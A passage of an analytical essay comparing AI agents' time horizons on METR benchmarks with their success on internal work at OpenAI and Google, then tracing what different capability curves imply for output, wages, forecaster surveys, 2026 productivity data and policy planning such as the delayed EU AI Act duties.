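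Some research tasks have no automatic test, so the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, again summarizing MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

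There was clearly some progress over that year, but two verbal grades aren't enough to determine the shape of a curve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

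### How large is the gap?

OpenAI's success rates can be turned into a rough time horizon with METR's formula. The geometric midpoints of the two length bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. The slope β is then the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands, divided by ln 2:

October: β = [ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65)] / ln 2 = 0.66

March: β = [ln(0.23/0.77) − ln(0.13/0.87)] / ln 2 = 1.00

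With these slopes, the 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon, which is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), was 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the success curve. On a flatter curve, the 80% point is further from the 50% point. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also an extrapolation, because it is far below the two-hour minimum of the shorter band.

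Naam bases most of his argument on the 80% horizon. METR had published no horizons for most of the newest models until the day before his essay came out, so he estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). His estimates for the models each company was using are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The best model available on September 1 has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these last two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the rough calculation above, and 9 minutes at Google.

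Google's data come from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google and OpenAI have different models and ways of working but arrived at similar horizons, so OpenAI's figure is less likely to be a fluke. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also states that some components of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. But it would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings, and a doubling of the horizon was worth roughly 5 ECI points when Epoch AI launched the index, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's new results also fit Naam's estimates quite well. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon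 is a quarter to a sixth of that, as was typical for earlier models, its 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours, close to the 6.6 hours implied by Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's internal results with the best model from any developer, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which Naam calculated for the companies' own models. Anthropic does report rapid progress. By its own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

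Anthropic's measure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. It counts Claude as leading a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. He is right that outsiders can't test the objection until Anthropic publishes more. But the missing data leaves the question open, and doesn't justify assuming that Anthropic's internal horizon is as short as the others.

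The most serious objection to a measure at 80% success is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, because the instructions contradict each other, the agent lacks access to a system, or the idea turns out to be wrong. If 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent never gets above 80%. If 15% are impossible, recalculating OpenAI's October success rates for the remaining tasks raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34 and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. Impossible tasks could therefore explain half of Naam's gap at 80%.

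The unit of measurement may also explain some of the gap, though Naam doesn't list it among the objections. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the code, METR's horizons have to be divided by 5 to 18 for comparison, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the size of this correction is a guess.

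The ratios are also sensitive to small improvements in the agent because the internal horizons are so short. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. If this is also true of tasks inside companies, a slightly better agent could go from a 12-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, which would cut the 33-fold gap to 13-fold.

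These corrections overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong, but any of them could shrink the gap considerably. A gap almost certainly exists. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The factor of 33 is much less certain, as is any single figure for real work. If monitoring and inference tasks take people equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% success corresponds to a 39-fold difference in horizon at October's slope, which is larger than the gap Naam found between the benchmark and OpenAI's work as a whole.

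### A constant discount or a widening gap?

A large gap doesn't necessarily change the long-run forecast much. If messiness always shortens the horizon by the same factor, as in the "messiness tax" from the first section, it only delays progress. A factor of 32 is five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months each. METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, so the discount between them has stayed roughly constant.

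If real work also has a longer doubling time, the gap itself grows exponentially. With d_b for the benchmark's doubling time and d_r for that of real work, the gap after t months is

gap(t) = gap(0) · 2^(t/d_b − t/d_r)

The table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI, which are an 80% horizon of 12 minutes in October 2026 and a 33-fold gap. It assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The other two doubling times, 5 months for OpenAI's 50% horizon and 19 months for its 80% horizon, come from the rough calculation above for March to October.

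| Doubling time on real work | Gap after two years | 80% horizon reaches a working day | 80% horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant discount) | 33-fold | spring 2028 | fall 2029 |
| 5 months | 120-fold | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| 19 months | 1,400-fold | 2035 | 2042 |

In the first two rows, the gap matters little to anyone planning a decade ahead. In the last row, agents can't reliably do a day's work until 2035, and benchmarks are close to useless as a guide to jobs. Progress is still exponential in all three rows, so even a widening gap is not evidence that progress on real work is logarithmic in time or nearing a ceiling.

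Naam concludes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario predict. The rough calculation agrees with him about the 80% horizon. But it depends on only four percentages, and small changes to them have very large effects:

| Assumption | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
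|---|---|---|
| Success rates as reported | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| October success on 4-to-8-hour tasks is 32% instead of 35% | 4.7 months | 6 months |
| 15% of delegated tasks are impossible in both months | 4.1 months | 7 months |

A change of three percentage points in one success rate cuts the doubling time at 80% from 19 months to 6. An AI classifier could easily be off by that much, and so could a comparison between two months if people delegated different tasks in each. The widening at 80% that Naam reports may be real, but these data can't establish it.

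The 50% horizon is a better basis for a conclusion because it is inside or close to the range of task lengths that OpenAI measured. Its doubling time is between 4 and 5 months in all three rows, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months. In the version with the reported success rates, the gap grew by a factor of about 1.5 between March and October. That is too little to rule out a constant discount, because the work that researchers delegated also changed. Even a doubling time of 5 months is shorter than the 7 months of METR's long-run trend, which is evidence against the idea that progress on real research work is stagnating.

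ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect time horizons far more than doubling times. Such errors could therefore make the gap between benchmarks and real work look larger or smaller than it is, but they are unlikely to make a constant gap look as if it were growing.

The gap between benchmarks and real work may widen somewhat because AI companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which depends on checkable answers and is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, gains in real work should follow benchmark gains after a delay, but if they carry over only partly, the gap will keep growing. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that the skills do carry over, but even their messiest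 tasks were much tidier than most research.

For now, the data best support the view that agents perform far worse on real work than on benchmarks but are still improving at it exponentially, perhaps somewhat more slowly than on benchmarks. The evidence is two months of success rates at one company, a few similar figures from another, and a comparison of messy and clean tasks from early 2025. All of it comes from software and AI research, where agents have had the most training and the most willing users. OpenAI could get better evidence fairly cheaply by rerunning a fixed sample of past requests with every new model and asking researchers to attempt some of them. Using a fixed sample would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate, and the researchers' failures would show how many of the requests were impossible.

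## From longer tasks to output, wages and jobs

A longer time horizon affects the economy only if employers pay for tasks of that length and if the work AI still can't do doesn't hold back everything else. Economists disagree widely about both. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

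### How much paid work a horizon covers

An invented example shows how a horizon turns into a share of the economy's work. Suppose that half of all paid hours go into tasks shorter than 4 hours, and that the logarithm of task length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of paid hours are then in tasks of between 54 minutes and 18 hours. If AI can do every task up to its horizon h, in hours, and nothing longer, it covers this share of the work:

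share = Φ(ln(h/4) / 1.5)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours cover about 18%, 50%, 82% and 97% of the work. Going from 50% to 97% takes four doublings. That is 14 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 28 months if each takes 7.

The table uses the four curves from the first section with every horizon divided by three, so they start at 4 hours and the S-curve has a ceiling of 8 hours.

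| Months from start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Logarithmic in time | S-curve, 8-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 82% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| 14 | 96% | 82% | 65% | 66% |
| 28 | over 99.9% | 97% | 70% | 68% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 79% | 68% |

On the logarithmic curve, a 16-hour horizon is 19 years away and a 64-hour horizon is more than three million years away. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours instead of 8 would leave less than 2% of the work out of reach.

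The example overstates AI's coverage in one respect, because a 50% horizon doesn't mean success on every shorter task. If success falls gradually with task length, with a slope β of 0.6 (about the same as METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5), a 64-hour horizon covers 81% of paid hours instead of 97%. Raising coverage from 50% to 97% then takes about nine doublings of the horizon, which is 33 months at the faster pace and more than five years at the slower one.

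### Barak's two years

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar calculation on the blog Windows on Theory. He assumes that the share of tasks that take a person at least T hours is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If horizons double every six months, that share falls from 1/2 to 1/32 in two years, so an industry goes from half to 97% automated.

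Barak calls the assumption "very rough and not really justified", and the gains it implies are much less dramatic when measured in paid hours than in number of tasks. Under the 1/T rule, there are half as many tasks of 2 to 4 hours as of 1 to 2 hours, but each takes twice as long, so every doubling of task length contains the same number of hours. Suppose tasks range from 1 hour to 1,024 hours (about half a working year), which is ten doublings. As AI's horizon grows from 2 hours to 32 hours, the share of tasks it covers rises from 50% to 97%, but its share of paid hours rises only from 10% to 50%.

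Past automation has also been far slower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year in US private business since 1950, and 4.2% in the computer industry since 1987. They got these rates by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade, a step they call "heroic". Barak's rate is 75% a year. At 1.7%, going from half of tasks to 97% would take about 160 years. Barak acknowledges the break with history and says that the two-year figure ignores how long employers take to adopt AI. Later in the same post, Barak suggests that 9% a year may be more reasonable.

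### The work that is left

Covering 97% of the work doesn't mean producing 97% more, or any other fixed amount. Suppose every unit of output needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does its share instantly and for free. If the people it replaces all move to the remaining tasks, output can rise until those tasks use up everybody's time. The limit is

output ≤ 1 / (1 − share automated)

times the original level. In the invented example, output can double at 50% coverage, rise 5.6-fold at 82% and rise 31-fold at 97%. Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks that were holding up the rest.

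AI that is fast but not infinitely fast gets less. Let ρ be the share of work that AI can't do and λ the productivity of AI on the rest, compared with people. Barak uses this formula for the gain in output:

output = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If ρ stays at one half and λ doubles every year from 1, output rises from 1 to 1.33, 1.60, 1.78 and 1.88. Its growth falls from 33% in the first year to 6% in the fourth, so economists who look only at output might conclude that AI had stalled when it was still improving exponentially.

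Large gains require ρ to shrink as well. Barak also considers a very aggressive case in which ρ falls fourfold and λ rises tenfold every year. The formula then gives three times the original output after one year and 14 times after two.

Barak's formula simplifies a model of research from the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the full model, the benefit of slightly better machines depends on their share of the research budget. If that share is 20%, making the machines 10% more productive speeds up research by about 2%. The share shrinks as machines improve at a fixed set of tasks and grows as they take over new ones.

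### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, people or machines can perform each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well tasks substitute for one another. At σ = 0, output requires every task in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, so any task can be a *weak link* that limits total output.

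If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of costs, with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If software, which is about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by less than 1%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Automating all cognitive labor, which accounts for roughly a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19% at the same σ. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple GDP. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from earlier technologies.

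The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. If they all move to the remaining work and do it equally well, and labor is the only input, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table applies these rules to the invented example.

| Share of work automated | Fixed proportions, people move | σ = 0.3, people don't move | σ = 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
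| 82% | 5.6 times | 2.1 times | 12 times |
| 97% | 31 times | 4.4 times | 135 times |

At 97% coverage, output differs 30-fold depending on whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. It's hard to believe that all of them could, since a former accountant can't simply start rewiring houses. But the lower figure is just as extreme, because it assumes that none of them ever finds other useful work.

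Computers are the best precedent for weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an essay by Charles Jones, a desktop machine today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put information technology at roughly 3% to 4.5% of the value produced in the economy since 1985. Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that their share of total spending hardly grew. Further improvements therefore applied to a small part of the economy's costs.

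Growth can still accelerate, because machines also do more and more of the research that improves machines. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If automation continues as in the past, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, even infinite productivity on the other 95% raises output only 3.6-fold, and growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

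These numbers are unstable. By the May talk, projected growth for 2040 in the faster case had risen from about 10% to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too low and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the dispute to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint.

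Some forecasts are low because they effectively assume that AI won't get any better. Tom Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, points out that this is true of two prominent ones, by Daron Acemoglu (0.06% a year) and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (1% a year). Both estimate the value of existing AI, so they aren't evidence for either an exponential or a logarithmic curve. Cunningham knows of only two very concrete economic forecasts that allow for much stronger AI. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples in 15 years, growing about 7.6% a year. In the other, Epoch AI's GATE model, AI can do all work by 2034, and world output has grown tenfold by then.

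### Why slow progress could still pay

Weak links keep fast AI progress from producing fast economic growth, but even slow progress could produce a lot of growth. In the invented example, AI that never gets past 8-hour tasks still covers 68% of paid hours. Under fixed proportions, output could then triple, an increase that would take 55 years at 2% annual growth. Employers could keep adopting such a system long after it stopped improving.

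Falling prices would push companies to automate more tasks, because some that AI can already do would become worth automating. The cost of matching a given AI score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. The effect on AI companies' revenue depends on how strongly demand responds. If the price falls by a factor f and use rises by a factor f^ε, total spending changes by a factor f^(ε − 1). With a 13-fold drop and an ε of 1.2, customers use 22 times as much AI and spend 67% more. With an ε of 0.5, they use 3.6 times as much and spend 72% less. Customers benefit either way, but AI companies can pay for their next models out of revenue only in the first case.

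Barak also estimates the value of cheap AI by counting it as extra workers. In a standard formula, output is proportional to capital^0.4 · labor^0.6. Adding 10 million virtual workers to a US labor force of 160 million then raises GDP by about 4%, adding 50 million raises it by 18%, and doubling the labor force raises it by about 50%. If AI's ability stayed fixed, Barak would expect falling costs to multiply the number of such workers tenfold each year, so a plateau in capability need not mean a plateau in output. But a virtual worker that can do only some of a job's tasks isn't equivalent to a human worker, and adding more copies of it wouldn't get the remaining tasks done.

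### Why wages can rise before they fall

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. As Jones notes in the May slides, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable.

If AI takes over 75% of the hours in a job, each worker can handle four times as many cases per hour, which tends to raise the hourly wage. The number of jobs falls unless customers want at least four times as many cases. At 97% automation, each worker handles 31 times as many, and few markets grow that much. At 100%, the worker competes directly with the machine and can't charge more than the machine costs. Jones's example is Uber drivers, who would lose their whole job to a self-driving car. A wage can therefore rise for years while AI steadily improves, and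 then collapse. Average wages follow this path in both strong-AI forecasts that Cunningham cites.

The division of income also depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the owners of capital end up with all income if machines eventually do everything. If people must always do a few percent of the tasks, capital's share falls toward zero, because nearly everything else becomes so cheap that almost all the money goes to the people doing that scarce work.

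### What forecasters expect

The largest attempt to connect capability with the economy is a Chicago Fed working paper. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Respondents gave forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

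- **Slow:** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

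An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Measure | Baseline | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in labor productivity, 2030 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
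| Unemployment, 2030 | – | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labor's share of output, 2030 | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Labor's share of output, 2050 | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the AI specialists expect 5.3%. The economists also expect 55% of adults to have or seek work in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 59.2% if it is slow and about 62% today. Karger and colleagues put the difference between the two scenarios at roughly 10 million people. Under rapid progress, the wealthiest tenth of households would hold 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. The economists also expect median income to rise fastest in this scenario, so typical households would gain, but the richest would gain more.

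These numbers are modest for a world in which machines outperform people at most things. In their written explanations, the economists mostly cite slow adoption, along with shortages of energy and chips and an aging population. Karger and colleagues concede that the survey may have anchored people to the past by displaying historical data prominently. The final sample also includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted.

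Differences between scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, so an economist who knew which scenario would come true would remain almost as uncertain about growth. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence against Cunningham's view that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about AI and hardly at all about economics.

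That conclusion may be too strong, because each scenario covers a wide range. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress could be picturing very different AI capabilities, and that difference would look like a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also became outdated quickly. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released as the survey was closing, already exceeds the one-day mark in the slow scenario for 2030, although METR's estimate is for tidy test tasks and the scenario's mark is for freelance jobs done at human cost. But a similar panel in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely, and its economic forecasts were almost the same.

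### The record in late 2026

US data for the third quarter of 2026 at first look like the start of a boom. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Output grew without an increase in hours worked. Labor's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the quarter and that the economy lost jobs in November.

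Over a longer period, productivity growth looks ordinary. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, between the economists' forecasts for slow and moderate progress. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

The statistics are also too noisy to answer the question well. The bureau revised its estimate of the third-quarter rate from 3.6% to 4.9%. That 1.3-point change is larger than the 1.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress in the economists' productivity forecasts. The yearly figure is steadier, but it also changed, from the 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. If yearly growth typically strays from its trend by about 1.2 points, it takes about four years of data to tell a 2.0% trend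 from a 3.2% trend with reasonable confidence. In that time, horizons would double seven times at the slower pace and 13 times at the faster one.

Each capability curve is compatible with many paths of output, so better statistics would not be enough. If weak links strongly limit output, AI could improve exponentially while productivity grew by 2.4% a year. If employers are only now adopting systems they could have used a year ago, productivity could surge even though progress in AI had slowed. Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. Jones and Tonetti's faster case looks wrong so far for the economy as a whole, since it has growth above 4% from the start. Their slower case adds so little before 2040 that nobody could detect it in 2026.

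The fall in labor's share is consistent with automation, but the decline began long before current AI, and the share also falls when profits rise for other reasons. It isn't directly comparable with the survey's 55.5% for 2025, which seems to be a different measure. Weak hiring is just as ambiguous. Reuters suggests the productivity surge could explain the sluggish job gains, but economists dismissed the November loss as a blip.

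AI company revenue is more closely tied to the technology than output, wages or jobs are. Its growth has slowed sharply at Anthropic and nearly stopped at OpenAI, but revenue doesn't measure what AI can do. The price of AI work of a given quality is falling 13-fold a year, so a company whose revenue stays flat for two months could be selling about 50% more of that work at the end than at the start. Revenue could also be flat because customers moved to a competitor.

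More specific data would help separate the explanations. AI Frontiers proposes watching how deeply health care and other heavily regulated industries adopt AI, whether wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, and whether patents per research dollar start to rise. In May, fewer than 10% of businesses in most sectors were using AI, according to the Census Bureau figures it cites. With adoption that low, national output mostly reflects work done without AI, so the shape of the capability curve will take a while to show up in it.

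## How the assumed curve changes policy planning

Governments write budgets, school curricula and safety rules years before they take effect, so every plan contains a guess about how capable AI will be by then. AI Frontiers compares these decisions to bets that policymakers may not know they are making, and describes two ways to lose them.

A government that prepares for explosive growth may borrow against tax revenue that never arrives, and end up with a debt crisis and rising inflation. If it prepares for modest growth instead, it may leave its unemployment system, retraining budget and regulations unchanged, and then face mass displacement. Regulators have the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Early rules can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

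Which error is worse depends on what a government can undo. A legislature can repeal a needless rule, but no one can recall an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) after its release. Public debt is also hard to reverse. AI Frontiers advises against simply averaging the forecasts. If AI will displace either almost nobody or a fifth of all workers, a program sized for a tenth will be the wrong size either way.

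### Sixteen months of European law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into other products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

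The effect of the 16-month delay depends heavily on the curve. The table shows what would happen to a system that starts with an 8-hour horizon.

| Curve | Doublings in 16 months | Growth | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 4.4 | 22-fold | 174 hours, about a working month |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.3 | 5-fold | 39 hours, about a working week |
| Logarithmic in time (τ = 12 months) | 0.9 | 1.8-fold | 15 hours |
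| Plateau | 0 | none | 8 hours |

This example illustrates lead time and does not estimate harm, because horizons mostly measure software skills and a bank may keep the same credit-scoring system for years. If progress plateaus, the delay could even be worthwhile, because companies would get more time to comply with rules that still fit the technology. On the fastest curve, the rules would first apply to systems quite unlike the ones legislators had in mind.

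Changing the date also took about eight months. The European Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). At the faster pace, that is enough time for more than two doublings. But the law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not suspend the duties that already applied to developers of general-purpose models. The rules most closely tied to the capability curve therefore stayed in place.

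### Five areas of policy

In the table, "slowing" means growth that is logarithmic in time, and "leveling off" means an S-curve close to its ceiling.

| Area | Exponential | Slowing | Leveling off | Worthwhile on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance and retraining | Prepare for large, sudden layoffs | Expand retraining as affected occupations become clear | Support workers as employers adopt existing AI | Modern claims systems; support that doesn't depend on why a job was lost |
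| Education | Favor short courses over long training for one occupation | Revise curricula every few years | Teach people to use stable tools well | Entry-level training places; skills in working with people |
| Public finance | Prepare to tax capital more as labor's share falls | Budget for modest extra growth | Budget only for gains from wider adoption | Spend AI revenue only after it arrives |
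| Power and data centers | Approve plants and power lines years ahead | Build in stages | Build for wider use of existing models | Grid improvements that other customers could use |
| Safety rules and testing | Short review cycles and powers granted in advance | Regular reviews | Detailed, lasting standards | Testing before release; incident reporting |

Fixing unemployment insurance is the easiest of these to justify, since it helps in any recession. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for the United States, notes that many states still run it on old computer systems that could not keep up with pandemic claims and took months to implement emergency extensions. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors such general programs over AI-specific ones because nobody knows which workers will need help. For example, a subsidy designed for radiologists after Hinton's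 warning would have gone to a profession whose numbers and pay were rising.

Retraining is less likely to help. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programs as mixed, with better results for short courses connected to specific employers. If AI improves quickly, the job someone is training for may also change before the course ends. Other measures suit only one kind of disruption. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers can preserve jobs through a temporary shock, but they can also prop up unproductive firms. Anthropic warns that some measures of this sort could worsen a lasting fall in demand for labor by tying income more tightly to employment.

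A student who started a four-year degree in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, after about 7 doublings at the slower exponential pace or 13 at the faster one, and no curriculum can keep up with either. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British departments use for planning, offers the more practical approach of looking for skills that keep their value in very different futures. Working with other people is one such skill. In the slow scenarios, skilled people are still better than AI at strategy, negotiation and building relationships, and in the fastest one, many new jobs depend on manual dexterity, physical presence or human connection.

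Entry-level jobs also deserve attention whichever curve planners assume, because AI replaces junior workers first in the British scenarios even when progress slows. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, compare these jobs to apprenticeships. Employers offer too few of them because a beginner they train may leave for a competitor. The shortage would grow if AI did the useful work that beginners now do while learning, and the government could subsidize training to counter it.

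Dynan and colleagues calculate that if AI adds half a percentage point to annual US productivity growth for 30 years, federal debt would still rise from 101% of GDP now to 136%, compared with the 175% that the Congressional Budget Office projects. Of the 39-point difference, 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that the slower spending growth would last, because Congress has historically let most spending outside the largest benefit programs keep pace with the economy. A government that commits the expected gains in advance could therefore have debt problems even if the growth arrives.

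The opposite error is also expensive. If income shifts from workers to owners of capital, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, because the US taxes labor more heavily than capital, while more people need support. But some responses cost too much to adopt as a precaution. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a basic income of $15,000 per person would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Individual investment accounts would cost less. Anthropic wants to move toward covering all working-age adults with them, and *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) also proposes raising people's income from capital. Such accounts grow slowly, so they have to start before any disruption is visible.

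Power and chips have the longest lead times. A chip plant takes three to five years to build, long enough for 10 to 17 doublings at 3.6 months each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, while all US data centers now use about 20. Planners who wait for proof of exponential growth will build too late to supply it, but building early may leave them with plants nobody needs. In one of the British scenarios, credit and business investment shrink after a market correction in 2028 and many start-ups collapse, though the UK avoids a recession.

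Decisions about electricity supply can also change the curve. Capability growth has depended heavily on compute, so a country that blocks new power supplies makes a slowdown more likely, at least for its own developers. If capability plateaus, the new supply might still be useful, because customers could keep finding uses for existing models. Building in stages is a sensible compromise, especially where other industries could use the same power lines.

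Some safety rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and these rules become outdated as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

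Testing would still be necessary during a slowdown. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in an older policy brief that even small gains in performance could unlock valuable or dangerous capabilities. It also reported early signs that growth in compute for the largest models was slowing. More recent estimates still put that growth at about fivefold per year, so a regulator who had become less vigilant because of those signs would have made a serious mistake.

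### What official scenarios assume

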